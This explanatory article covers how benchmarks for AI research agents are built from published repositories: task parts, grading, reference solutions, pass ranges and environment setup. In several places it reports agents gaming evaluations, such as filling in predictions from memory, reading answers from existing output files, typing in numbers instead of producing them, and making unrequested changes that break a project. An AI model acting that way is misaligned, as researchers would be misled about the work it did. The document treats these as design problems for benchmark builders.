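# How benchmarks for AI research agents are built from tasks that run code and modify existing repositories

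## What a repository-based research task contains

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare systems. Benchmarks for AI research agents cover parts of a machine-learning researcher's job. Many of them start from a published paper with released code. The system under test has to change that code to run a new experiment, and the benchmark's designers check the output. This system is called an *agent*, which is a language model together with the program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. That program is called the *scaffold* (some papers call it a harness), and it supplies the model's tools, its memory and the loop in which it works.

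*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains twelve such tasks. One extends *WinoDict*, a 2023 paper that used puzzles about what a pronoun refers to to test whether a language model can learn a made-up word from a definition in its prompt. The new experiment replaces the made-up words with real English ones. Its hypothesis is that models have more trouble giving a familiar word a new meaning, and that the word's frequency may matter too. The agent receives the paper, its code and about a page of text describing the experiment. It must edit the code so that a single script builds three new datasets (common words, rare words and words of any frequency), runs a language model on each and saves three files of results. The agent submits only its edits. Edwards and colleagues apply these to a clean copy of the code, run the script on their own machine and compare the three files with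 the output of an expert's version.

### The parts of a task

The agent starts from a *repository*, the folder of code, settings and documentation that came out with the paper, with its history of changes. It returns a *patch*, a file listing the exact lines that it added, changed or removed. Another RExBench task is to retrain a model without early stopping, the practice of ending training once the model stops improving on held-out data. In an invented and much simplified repository, the patch for that might read:

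```
--- a/train.py
+++ b/train.py
@@ -12,3 +12,3 @@
 model = load_model("small")
-early_stopping = True
+early_stopping = False
 train(model, early_stopping, seed=1)
```

The minus sign marks the line to remove, and the plus sign marks the line to add. The other two lines of code are unchanged and help the patching program find where to make the change. Real patches are longer, and the largest reference patches in RExBench change hundreds of lines.

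The *instruction* is the text describing what the agent must do and deliver. Much of it consists of *fixed parameters*, which are choices the agent may not change. For WinoDict these include the language model (Gemma 2 9B), the number of worked examples in each prompt (five) and the position of the definition (after the puzzle). A *required edit* is a code change that the experiment needs in order to run. The original WinoDict method uses made-up words, so new code must draw real words from lists the designers supply and inflect them, so that a past-tense verb gets a past-tense replacement. A *control condition* is a comparison run that differs from the main run only in the factor under study. Here the dataset with words of any frequency can serve as a control for the other two datasets.

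Designers also decide which actions the agent may take and which files or lines it may change, called the *editable scope*. For WinoDict the scope is wide, but the agent may change only what the new experiment requires. Edwards and colleagues let the more capable of their two scaffolds search files, run shell commands and browse the web, but they disabled Python in both. An agent therefore could not test its experiment before submitting it, which put it at a real disadvantage to a human programmer.

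The software environment is the operating system and code libraries, at stated versions, that the code runs on. Designers usually pack it into a container, a sealed bundle that behaves the same on any suitable machine. The task also sets limits on time and computing power. Edwards and colleagues stopped every run after twelve hours. Their own solutions all finished within six hours on hardware no larger than a single A100, a processor common in machine learning.

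Grading requires something to compare the agent's result against. A *reference solution*, often called "gold" in papers, is a working implementation written by the benchmark's designers or the paper's authors. The *pass range* is the interval of results that counts as correct. If a program gives the same answer every time, the range can be a single exact value. Other benchmarks use a *baseline*, which is an existing method's result that the agent has to match or beat. The *grader* is the script, model or person that judges the agent's result.

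By 2026 these parts had a common file layout. Harbor is a framework that runs agent tasks, and its documentation, *Overview*, describes a task as a folder containing an instruction, a configuration file, an environment, a solution and tests. A test script must write a numerical reward to a set location. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes AARRI-Bench, which uses this format for chores from the daily work of AI researchers.

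### How it differs from fixing a bug

Repository-based research tasks most closely resemble software repair. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. A model receives a bug report or feature request and the project's whole codebase, and produces a patch. The grader runs tests that came with the developers' own fix. At least one of these tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and a median of 51 further tests per problem check that everything else still works. The developers' fixes average 32.8 lines across 1.7 files, in codebases that average 438,000 lines.

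A repaired program either passes its tests or fails them, but an experiment produces a measurement, such as an accuracy of 61%, and the number alone is not enough to tell whether it is right. If Gemma scores worse on common words than on rare ones, the result may be a real finding, or it may come from a mistake in the code that sorts the words.

Measurements also vary by chance. Programs use random numbers to set a model's starting values, to shuffle its training data or, in the WinoDict task, to pick replacement words. A *seed* is the number that starts those random choices, and a researcher can repeat a run by reusing its seed. The script might pick "river" and "ladder" every time it runs with seed 1, and "engine" and "coin" with seed 2. Edwards and colleagues fixed the seeds wherever they could. They also ran submissions on the same type of hardware as their reference solutions, since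 small numerical differences between processors can shift a result. Agents add more randomness, because a model given the same instruction twice may write two different patches, so each agent attempted each task five times.

A program can also run without crashing but test the wrong thing. Edwards and colleagues call this an implicit error, and it was one of their most worrying observations. In their 2025 tests, the best agent (Claude 4 Sonnet in a scaffold called OpenHands) produced code that ran in 68% of attempts and gave the right result in 33%, so slightly more than half of the programs that ran gave the wrong result. The causes were often trivial, such as an incorrect setting or an unrequested change. Of 24 such errors, 16 needed only a small local repair, but finding them took a full review of the agent's edits, and even the experts who had written the reference solutions could not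 always trace them easily.

The figures from Edwards and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that implicit errors become more common as models improve. The gap between the share of attempts whose code ran and the share whose code was correct rose from 18 percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 35 for Claude 4 Sonnet. It then fell to 28 for Claude 4.5 Opus, which they added later and which succeeded in 42% of attempts. A weak model's code tends to crash before it can produce a misleading result, so implicit errors should rise somewhat as crashes become rarer, but that rise need not continue.

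### Earlier benchmarks

This line of benchmarks began in October 2023 with MLAgentBench, a set of 15 tasks introduced in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023). Each task had a description and a folder of files. The agent could read and write files and run any Python script, up to a cap of 30 or 50 actions depending on the model. In many tasks the folder held a simple working model, and an attempt succeeded if the agent beat that baseline by more than 10%. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) cut the set to 13 tasks and reported an average success rate of 37.5% for the best agent, which ran on Claude 3 Opus. Success ranged from 100% on old, well-known datasets to 0% on some recent contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. *Contamination*, the presence of a task's solution in a model's training data,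 may explain part of that spread, but the recent contests may also be harder.

*FML-bench* (2025) criticised MLAgentBench because most of its tasks consist of a single script, unlike real projects. SWE-bench, from the same month as MLAgentBench, had full-sized repositories, but its tasks involved no experiments. Claude 2, the best model in the original SWE-bench tests, resolved only 1.96% of the problems.

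*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 Kaggle competitions into tasks and used the human leaderboards to award agents bronze, silver or gold medals. OpenAI's o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. Results depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, a scaffold made for Kaggle contests, but in 0.8% with the scaffold from MLAgentBench. The rules also had to forbid agents from filling in predictions from memory without training a model. Doing so would be *specification gaming*, which means earning the score without doing the work the designers wanted to measure.

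RE-Bench, which the evaluation organisation METR released in late 2024, has only seven tasks. Its designers built each environment by hand around a problem in machine-learning research engineering, and had human experts and agents work on it under the same conditions. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the benchmark's purpose as comparing what agents and people get done within a fixed time budget. Scores in open-ended engineering can always go a little higher, so there is no natural pass mark, and the human results provide a standard instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, rated all seven tasks at eight hours and counted an agent as successful if it reached the average score of human attempts lasting seven to nine hours. This method is expensive because every human attempt takes a specialist's working day,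 and the quality of the pass mark depends on the people whose attempts set it.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) required agents to reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, without looking at the authors' code. It reran each submission on a fresh machine, to distinguish results the code produced from numbers the agent had typed in, and graded it against a detailed rubric. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. However, a published paper's results are already public, often along with code that may have been in the model's training data. RExBench gives the agent the authors' code and asks for an experiment whose result, as far as its designers know, is nowhere online. *FrontierCS 2* (October 2026) still uses this general form, scoring patches and grading most tasks against code that the papers' authors released.

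### Realism and automatic grading

Edwards and colleagues wanted their benchmark to consist of extensions that a researcher might really try, and to be graded without a human. They describe these aims as "to some extent in conflict". Real extensions tend to be open-ended, which makes them difficult or impossible to assess automatically. If designers narrow a task until a simple script can score it, the task may no longer resemble research.

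According to a rule of thumb in *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), if two experts each write a checking program from the same well-specified instruction, any submission that passes one program should pass the other. "See whether WinoDict works with real words" would fail this test. One expert might use only nouns, another might choose a different language model, and each would reject the other's sensible numbers. The actual instruction fixes a long list of parameters to prevent this.

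As a compromise, RExBench lets an agent write the code in any way, provided that the results agree with the reference solution. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that this requires much clearer instructions than researchers normally receive. A doctoral student is more likely to hear "How about we try X this time?" from a supervisor and then have to work out by trial and error what X should mean, a stage that the benchmark leaves out.

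Much of the difficulty may now lie in choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and had the papers' original authors review the results. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. The reviewers firmly rejected both of the agents' papers, citing poorly justified choices of data and experiments and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold had nearly all the same problems.

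## Choosing a paper and the change the agent must make

A designer who starts from a published paper must first decide what the agent will do with it. Most benchmarks use one of five task forms, which differ in how much code the agent starts with and in where the right answer comes from.

| Task form | What the agent receives | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the code | Complete code and data | Output of the authors' code |
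| Restore removed code | The paper, and code with parts missing | Output of the authors' complete code |
| Add a new experiment | The paper, its code and an instruction | Output of a reference solution written by the designers |
| Beat a baseline | Code, data and an existing method's score | No single right answer; the existing score is the mark to beat |
| Rebuild from the paper | The paper alone | The published results, and a rubric for the paper |

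The forms also differ in how much an agent can get right without understanding the research.

### Rerunning the authors' code

The simplest task is to get released code working and report what it produces. CORE-Bench sets this task for papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. It takes code and data from Code Ocean, a website that hosts runnable bundles of research software, and includes only papers whose results its designers could reproduce. At the hardest level the agent gets the code, the data and the README (the notes that come with a repository), but no container and no script that starts the experiment. It has to install the right libraries, work out which commands to run and answer questions about the output.

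Designers can produce these answers easily, since they only have to run the code. But an agent can get them all right through good system administration, without understanding the paper. Some tasks don't even require it to run code. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found that 20 of the 45 hardest-level tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an output file already in the folder. They corrected or dropped the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 100% in one scaffold, and several other agents scored 97.4%. Accuracy at rerunning code therefore no longer separates the leading agents, though every other task form that supplies a repository still depends on this skill.

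### Restoring removed code

Designers can make a harder task from the same materials by deleting part of a working repository and asking the agent to restore it. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutoExperiment, a benchmark that is built this way.

Kim and colleagues began with four papers that other researchers had already replicated for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. A successful replication is evidence that the paper contains enough information to write the code. They also reran the original code and looked for good documentation and a close match between text and code. Two papers are about explaining what image classifiers base their decisions on, one is about fairness in recommendation systems, and one is about making text-to-image models more inclusive.

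In these four repositories, they replaced the contents of 85 functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) with a line that raises an error. They used only functions whose removal stopped an experiment from running. The average function is 26 lines long. The agent receives the damaged repository, the paper without its numerical results, and the command that runs the experiments. It may run that command and debug its code, within limits of 50 actions, 30 minutes and one dollar of model use. It passes if every result it reports is within 5% of the original code's result. A task with one missing function has about six results to match.

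Some of the original experiments would take too long to run, so Kim and colleagues shortened them, for instance by reducing the number of training steps. They checked the shortened versions on 92 attempts, and about 96% of the attempts that passed the shortened tests also passed the full ones.

One of the missing functions computes a penalty for training an image classifier. Each pixel has an attribution *A*, a number for how much it influenced the classifier's decision, and a mask value *M*, which is 1 inside a box around the object and 0 outside it. The penalty adds up the following quantity over all pixels:

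(1 − *M*) × *A*²

Inside the box the first factor is zero, so the penalty counts only background pixels, and training pushes the classifier to stop relying on them. In a run that Kim and colleagues published, GPT-4o found the description in the paper and wrote the function in a few lines. The script crashed because two arrays were on different processors, so the agent moved one to the other's processor. The agent had to turn a formula into code, but it did not need to understand the purpose of the penalty.

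#### The number of missing functions

With one function missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks, GPT-4o 35.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31.8% and GPT-4o-mini 27.1%. With two missing, both Claude models fell to 9.6%, GPT-4o to 8.5% and GPT-4o-mini to 2.1%. With five missing, most of the models passed almost no tasks. Newer models have replaced all four, but the steep drop is still useful to benchmark designers.

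Designers can make the benchmark harder by removing more functions while keeping the same papers, commands and pass range. With every function gone, the agent would be close to rebuilding the paper's code from scratch. A paper with 23 functions gives 253 possible pairs to remove, and the four papers together give 977 pairs and 275,990 groups of five. Kim and colleagues tested at most 100 tasks for each number of missing functions.

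Much of the fall, however, would be expected from having to get two functions right instead of one. A model that gets one function right 36.5% of the time would get two unrelated functions right about 13% of the time (0.365 × 0.365), which is not far above the observed 9.6% (nine of 94 tasks). The number of results to match also rises, from about six per task to almost nine, and a single miss fails the whole task.

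The mix of papers also favors one repository when tasks combine several functions. The largest of the four repositories supplies 33 of the 85 functions, or 39% of the single-function tasks, but 54% of the possible pairs and 86% of the possible groups of five, because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of functions. Kim and colleagues chose their test tasks at random. If every combination was equally likely to be chosen, their hardest setting was largely a test of one repository. A designer who copies the method could avoid this by drawing the same number of tasks from each paper.

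#### Removing the paper

Kim and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without access to the paper. With one function missing, it passed 34.1% of the tasks, compared with 35.3% when it had the paper, a difference of one task out of 85. The agent could often infer the missing code from the functions around it, and it tended to imitate their style more than it followed the paper's text. The paper mattered more as more code was removed, and without it the agent failed every task once four functions were missing.

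The single-function version therefore mostly measures code completion, even though it uses research code and every agent receives the paper. Running the agent once with the paper and once without is an easy check worth doing on any benchmark meant to test whether agents can implement ideas from papers. ResearchCodeBench, for example, has 212 tasks that involve coding new machine-learning ideas. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, reports a best score of 37.3% on it, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that score is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the solution an agent could infer from the surrounding code.

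The ability to run code also made a large difference. The agents' first attempts at AutoExperiment tasks crashed 69.4% of the time, but 29.1% of runs recovered to produce working code, and 18.6% ended with correct code. GPT-4o passed only 8.3% of tasks when Kim and colleagues had it follow a fixed series of steps with no chance to debug.

### Adding a new experiment

When the task is to add an experiment, as in Edwards and colleagues' RExBench, someone has to write the answer first. Each of the twelve RExBench tasks changes a paper's model, algorithm, data or evaluation method. Ten tasks each build on a single paper, and the other two implement an idea from a second paper in the first paper's code.

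One of these two starts from a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used a *probe*, a small model used to predict the state of the board from the larger model's internal activity. The original probe labels each piece as black or white, and the agent must change these labels to current player or opponent. The change addresses a real scientific question about how the model represents the game, but an agent can make it correctly without knowing why the question is interesting. The designers have already chosen the hypothesis and the comparison, so the agent's remaining task is to find every place in the code that the change affects.

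Several other tasks replace one language model with another. Edwards and colleagues say that most of their extensions need no major rewriting and would not be very hard for a PhD-level expert. A high score on RExBench would be good evidence that an agent can carry out a well-described experiment in unfamiliar code.

### Beating a baseline

Designers can leave room for the agent's own ideas by giving it a score to beat and letting it choose the method. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) built five such tasks from award-level papers at 2025 conferences. It kept each repository's datasets, evaluation code and baselines but removed the paper's proposed method. The agent has to invent something better than the baselines, and the original method's score serves as a rough upper limit. *FrontierCS 2* also starts from repositories with the paper's method removed.

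In one task, the agent must improve how a language model splits materials-science text into tokens, the short pieces of text the model processes. The repository contains data loaders and existing tokenization methods. The instruction states the goal and includes a results table with blanks for the agent's method. The table covers twelve sub-tasks, such as finding the names of materials in a sentence. The agent had 12 hours and $10 of model use.

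Removing a method can easily break the code around it or leave clues about how it worked. Garikaparthi and colleagues put each method back into the stripped repository and confirmed that it reproduced the paper's scores, with small deviations. They also checked by hand that the starter code ran and that no hint of the method remained. Restoring the method is a particularly good test because it shows that the data and evaluation code still work and that a known solution can reach the published score.

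An agent running on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task. It beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 runs, on a task about explaining predictions from time-series data, and the abstract describes this run as surpassing the authors' solution. The run's overall win comes from averaging the task's two measures. It scored 0.589 on one, against 0.463 for the authors' method, but 0.525 on the other, which is below even the baseline's 0.573.

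Agents may fail at such a task because they lack a good idea or because they cannot carry one out. Garikaparthi and colleagues tried to separate these causes by giving the agent a hint, a short description of the withheld method without code or settings. On a task about learning new image classes without forgetting old ones, accuracy with the hint was 78.5%, slightly below the best run without it (80.4%) and well below the baseline (86.75%). On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent described the idea correctly in its plan, but the component meant to generate training data never produced any. They conclude that execution is the bigger obstacle, but there were few hinted runs, and on the materials task the hint raised the best score from 49% to 83% of the original paper's result.

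The code left in the repository may also narrow the agents' ideas. Across more than 20 runs of the image-class task, the methods had different names, but all of them combined small add-on modules with a penalty for changing important parts of the model. Garikaparthi and colleagues suspect that agents often settled on an approach early because of the baselines they could see. Keeping the baselines gives agents a fair starting point, but agents may copy them.

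An agent can beat a baseline with little understanding, for example by trying many learning rates or training for longer. This is a problem only if the designers want to measure research ideas. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) counts better optimisation as a legitimate way to improve on a published result, and its 48 tasks reward any valid gain.

### Rebuilding from the paper alone

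PaperBench leaves the least room for copying because the agent has no surrounding code from which to infer a missing piece. It has to read the paper closely, fill in omitted details and get the whole experiment running. Grading takes designers more work because two correct versions may have no files in common.

A variant called PaperBench Code-Dev saves effort by grading the code without running it. The AI developer Qwen reports 93.0% on this variant for its model Qwen3.8-Max. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the variant does not check whether the code works or reproduces the paper's findings. An agent could earn much of the credit with code that has all the expected parts but a fatal mistake in one of them.

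In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), agents try to rediscover findings rather than rebuild code. It has 30 core tasks on the behaviour of language models and ten from other areas. The answer again comes from a published paper, so an agent may know or guess it before running anything.

### Filtering out unusable papers

Most published papers are unsuitable, whatever form the task takes. Their code may not run, their data may no longer be available, or a single experiment may need a month on a large cluster. Benchmark designers have put very different amounts of effort into dealing with these problems.

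Edwards and colleagues chose papers that their team knew well and placed three constraints on each proposed extension:

- The original results that matter for the extension must replicate. Without this, a strange result in the new experiment might come from a fault in the old one.
- The reference solution must itself replicate. This excludes experiments on a model available only through a company's online service, because the company may withdraw it.
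- The reference solution must run in under 12 hours on a single A100 processor.

An expert reproduced the paper's results on the machines used for grading, then wrote the solution, and at least one other team member validated it. This is slow, but the designers then know each task is possible and have a measured answer for it.

Moukpe and colleagues filtered papers on a larger scale. They searched Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to their code and results, and found about 380 papers published after January 2024 with public materials and a clear measure of success. A worker then spent 15 to 20 minutes on each repository, following the README, installing the software, finding the data and checking that training would start on one processor. They discarded repositories with problems such as missing modules, inaccessible data or an estimated training time above 24 hours, which left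 48, about one in eight.

At that rate the whole check takes around 100 to 130 hours of work, which is modest for 48 tasks. However, it cannot confirm the published score, because training may take up to a day and the worker only sees it begin. If the released code scores higher than the paper reports, an agent could appear to improve on the baseline by running the code unchanged, and if it scores lower, the agent starts below the baseline. Rerunning each baseline to the end and using that score instead would remove most of this uncertainty.

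The time limit also affects which repositories are included. Moukpe and colleagues wanted authentic, imperfect codebases, but the limit excludes any repository that takes an afternoon to install, so the benchmark loses some of the most realistic difficulties.

ResearchGym combined automatic filtering with a long manual check. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers and had GPT-5 fill in a form for each, recording whether the code was public, whether evaluation was objective and how much memory the experiments needed. After checking 100 of the forms by hand, they used the full set to cut the list to 90 papers. People then chose five that had objective grading, manageable run times and room for new ideas. It is unclear how well five tasks chosen this carefully represent machine-learning research, but repeating the checks described earlier on all 90 papers would have taken a lot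 of work.

### Extracting tasks semi-automatically

Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) aimed for scale instead in *EXP-Bench*. They produced 461 tasks from 51 papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and language models did most of the task construction. Each task gives the agent a research question, an outline of the method and a repository with some files hidden. The agent must design the experiment, write and run the code, and draw a conclusion. The pipeline for constructing tasks has six main steps.

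1. Select influential papers with public code, using citation counts and the repository's popularity.
2. Convert each paper into searchable text, tables and figures. A language model looks for the main findings, then goes through the evaluation sections one at a time to find possible research questions. It searches the full paper again, including appendices, for settings it missed. The product is a question, a method and an expected outcome.
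3. Give this to an agent that has the complete repository, a terminal and a web browser. The agent looks for the existing scripts that would produce the expected outcome.
4. Run those scripts in a clean container and compare the output with the paper. If they fail, the agent tries again.
5. Turn the working scripts into a written list of implementation requirements, which becomes part of the reference for grading.
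6. Have a person compare the finished task with the paper and code. Then hide the README, the relevant scripts and any other files that would reveal the answer.

The third step works because a solution is easier to find when the answer is known. The extraction agent can search for scripts that lead to a particular result, while the agent under test has only the question. Kon and colleagues can therefore use a model of limited ability to build tasks that such a model could not solve.

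The pipeline cannot create new experiments because the reference comes entirely from scripts that the authors had already released. A language model may also misread a paper, and the final human review is deliberately light. For tasks with no matching implementation, a person checks that the question agrees with the paper, but there is no working solution to run. The best agent completed only 0.5% of experiments correctly from start to finish, and with a score that low, it is difficult to tell how many failures came from weak agents and how many from faulty tasks.

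Larger task sets give more precise scores. In a set of twelve tasks, one task is worth more than eight percentage points, while in a set of 461 it is worth about 0.2. But the EXP-Bench tasks come in groups of about nine per paper, and an agent that cannot install a paper's software may fail the whole group, so the set is less informative than tasks from 461 separate papers would be. Adding tasks also doesn't correct wrong reference answers. For comparing a few agents, a dozen tasks with expert solutions are probably easier to trust, if the agents differ widely. A set of several hundred is better suited to cataloguing common failures across many fields, or to training agents, which Kon and colleagues suggest as a next step.

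### Generating whole environments

*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) builds tasks without a source paper or a human reviewer. GPT-5 invents a research topic, proposes a task and names a dataset, and the program searches Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, for the closest match. GPT-5 then writes a simple baseline and the evaluation script, and an agent running on GPT-5 attempts the task. If anything crashes or the score is not a finite number, the program either has GPT-5 repair the code or starts the code over. Of 1,000 topics, 914 had a usable dataset or needed none, and 555 became working tasks.

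Cai and colleagues count a task as "working" if it runs to the end and returns a score, so a task whose evaluation script measures the wrong thing could still pass. They ran GPT-5 up to 256 times on each of the 555 tasks, and on 72 of them it never produced a valid solution. They take this as a sign that the tasks cover a good range of difficulty. Some of those 72 may be impossible rather than hard, however, and the automatic check does not show which.

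These faults matter less for Cai and colleagues' purpose, which was to train smaller models on GPT-5's attempts. The trained models did improve on existing benchmarks, including by 5.7% to 9.1% on MLGym. Some bad tasks are less of a problem in a training set, as long as models learn something useful from the good ones, than in a benchmark, where each bad task directly affects the score.

### Taking tasks from real work sessions

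The tasks described so far all begin with a fairly tidy request. In practice, researchers more often ask an AI agent for one step in a project already under way, in a folder full of old drafts and failed attempts. ARE-bench, which Lin and colleagues released in November 2026, has 75 tasks taken from recorded sessions in which researchers used agents on their own projects.

Lin and colleagues kept part of a session only if the record contained evidence for at least one main requirement, the work was of medium or high difficulty, the researcher's goals could be recovered, and the outcome could be checked. They then picked one request and rebuilt the folder as it stood when the request was made, replaying the recorded changes to its files without cleaning it up. The folders have 41 files on average, and in about two-thirds of tasks an earlier agent produced some of them. The instruction contains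 the request and a summary of earlier requests that still apply, about ten on average.

Lin and colleagues turned what the researcher wanted into a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no items per task. They didn't use the original agent's output as the reference because the researcher was often unhappy with it. The researcher's later complaints in the session helped reveal unstated requirements, which Lin and colleagues included only if a competent researcher could have inferred them at the time of the request. They also tested the language model grader on an empty submission and on a fabricated one that looked complete, both of which should score badly.

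This design can catch agents that fulfill the request but damage the project. In one task, the agent has to repair a program that has stopped training. Two attempts got training to resume, but one changed how the program handled coordinates and measured errors, so the program no longer implemented the method in the researcher's reference paper. That attempt passed 16 of 20 checklist items, while the other passed all 20. A test that checked only whether training resumed would have passed both.

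The same pattern appears in the overall scores. Three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3, each met the explicit requirements and general professional standards in about 69% of attempts. When Lin and colleagues also counted requirements from earlier requests and from the files in the folder, the three models' rates fell to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, satisfied the full checklist in 66.2% of attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 56.9%.

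ARE-bench probably reflects how researchers use agents in 2026 better than the other benchmarks here, but it covers less of the experimental work. Its tasks range from surveying literature to writing, and only eight of the 75 use GPUs, on which researchers train most models. Because outcomes must be checkable, it also excludes the vaguest requests, where a researcher does not yet know what a good result would look like.

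## Building the reference solution and setting the pass range

Once designers have chosen a paper and a change, they have to run the new experiment themselves. Their result becomes the right answer, so a mistake in their code would make correct submissions fail. They must also decide how far a submission's result can be from theirs and still pass, because correct versions of an experiment often produce slightly different numbers.

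### Writing and checking the reference solution

For each RExBench task, Edwards and colleagues had an expert reproduce the original results, write the reference solution and record its output. Another author checked the work. The expert wrote the instruction last, and several authors revised it over multiple rounds. Reproducing the original results is worth the time because published results may not be reproducible. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a long replication effort that reproduced only 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code.

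Edwards and colleagues required a paper's important trends to replicate, but not every number. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter standard. Each of its 140 tasks asks the agent to improve one part of a machine-learning system, such as its optimizer, and supplies at least three existing methods as baselines. Lyu, Yang and colleagues rewrote each baseline to fit the task's code, and if it did not reach its published performance, they revised the task. *MLS-Bench* needs this standard because it scores agents relative to the baselines, and an agent could easily beat a baseline that performs below its usual level.

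The check by another author may miss the errors that matter most, because research code can run normally and give a wrong answer, whether an expert or an agent wrote it. A stronger check would have a second expert write the experiment from the instruction alone and compare the results. This roughly doubles the work, but it shows how much the results of two correct programs differ. In the WinoDict task, one expert's script might use the same replacement word in several puzzles while another's never repeats a word. Their accuracies could differ slightly, even though both scripts follow the instruction.

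Comparing results instead of code can change whether an attempt passes. One RExBench task is to extend an experiment on instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) to a different language model. Claude 4 Sonnet edited none of the files that the reference solution edits, but it got the right result in two of five attempts, both of which would have failed if the grader had compared code.

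### Keeping the conditions the same

An agent's result is comparable with the reference only if both programs run under the same conditions. Software often makes this difficult, because research code tends to depend on libraries that have since changed, and its authors may not have recorded which versions they used. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study in which only 25% of R files from a data archive ran on the first try. It also cites a study in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks (files that combine code, text and results) did not document the outside libraries they needed.

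In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026), notebooks that came with a list of libraries were only slightly more reproducible than those without one, with average reproducibility scores of 0.261 and 0.234. Containers helped more, resolving installation errors in 64 of 96 repositories.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchEnvBench*, tested whether agents could do this setup work themselves. They selected 44 AI repositories created since January 2024 and confirmed by hand that each could run. The agent started in a container with GPU drivers but no machine-learning libraries, and had to install everything that the repository's code needed. Hidden tests then checked the finished environment:

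| Check | Repositories tested | Success rates of the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| The repository's main script runs without a GPU | 29 | 51.7% to 58.6% |
| The machine-learning library can detect the GPU | 44 | 79.5% to 93.2% |
| The script runs on one GPU | 43 | 41.9% to 48.8% |
| The script runs across several GPUs | 32 | 34.4% to 37.5% |

The agents used GPT-5.1-Codex, GLM-4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of DeepSeek-V3.1, all of which newer models have replaced. The rates measure how well these agents install software, not what share of research code is broken. The gap between the second and third rows is more useful to a benchmark designer, because it shows that an environment can look ready when it isn't.

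For the Sapiens repository, for example, two agents installed libraries that could detect the GPU, but the training script crashed as soon as it loaded mmcv, a computer-vision library. The crash happened because mmcv was missing a part that has to be compiled for the exact versions of the other software. One agent had spent 12.4 minutes building an environment of 11.67 gigabytes. Designers should therefore test a container by running the whole experiment, since checking that the libraries load would have missed this fault.

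Setup was still difficult for newer models. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) reported success rates on 51 research repositories ranging from 7.8% for GPT-5.4-Mini to 51.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Older repositories were more likely to need changes to work with modern software. Five of the ten from 2011 to 2018 did, compared with three of the 41 newer ones.

For every task, Wang, Qian and colleagues also wrote a script that builds a working environment on a clean machine, and all 51 environments passed the hidden tests. Other designers would do well to copy this, because a script records steps that people may forget if they repair a container by hand.

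Edwards and colleagues set up the software environment for the agents. They listed the version of every package, built a container for each task and, in the WinoDict instruction, told agents not to install anything. This removes part of a researcher's work, but otherwise an agent could fail a task about learning new words because of a missing library.

#### Hardware

The same program can also give different results on different processors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested language models under *greedy decoding*, in which a model always picks the most likely next token. This removes deliberate randomness, so many researchers expect identical output every time. But the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the number of prompts processed together all changed the results. Across 12 combinations of these settings, the accuracy of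 one small reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9%. (The standard deviation measures how widely results spread around their average.)

The cause is rounding. The model stored numbers in BF16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. A rounding difference can change which token is most likely, and all the text after that point may then differ. The contest has only 30 questions, so one changed answer can move the score by more than three percentage points. With FP32, a more precise format that needs twice the memory, the variation almost disappeared.

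RExBench avoids most of this problem by using matching hardware. Eight tasks use an A100 GPU, two use an older K80 GPU, and two need no GPU.

#### Seeds and time limits

A fixed seed makes a program's results repeatable, but two correct programs can still get different results from the same seed. For example, if the WinoDict reference solution picks its nouns before its verbs and an agent's script picks the verbs first, the two scripts will choose different words and may get slightly different accuracies, so the pass range has to allow for this variation.

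Time limits need some slack as well, since correct code may be slower than the reference. RExBench's limit is about twice the run time of its slowest reference solution. Agents rarely seem to lack computing time, though. RECLAIM gives agents a budget of GPU time to reproduce a published result, and Salunkhe and colleagues found that failed attempts used only 29% of that budget on average.

### Shortening long experiments

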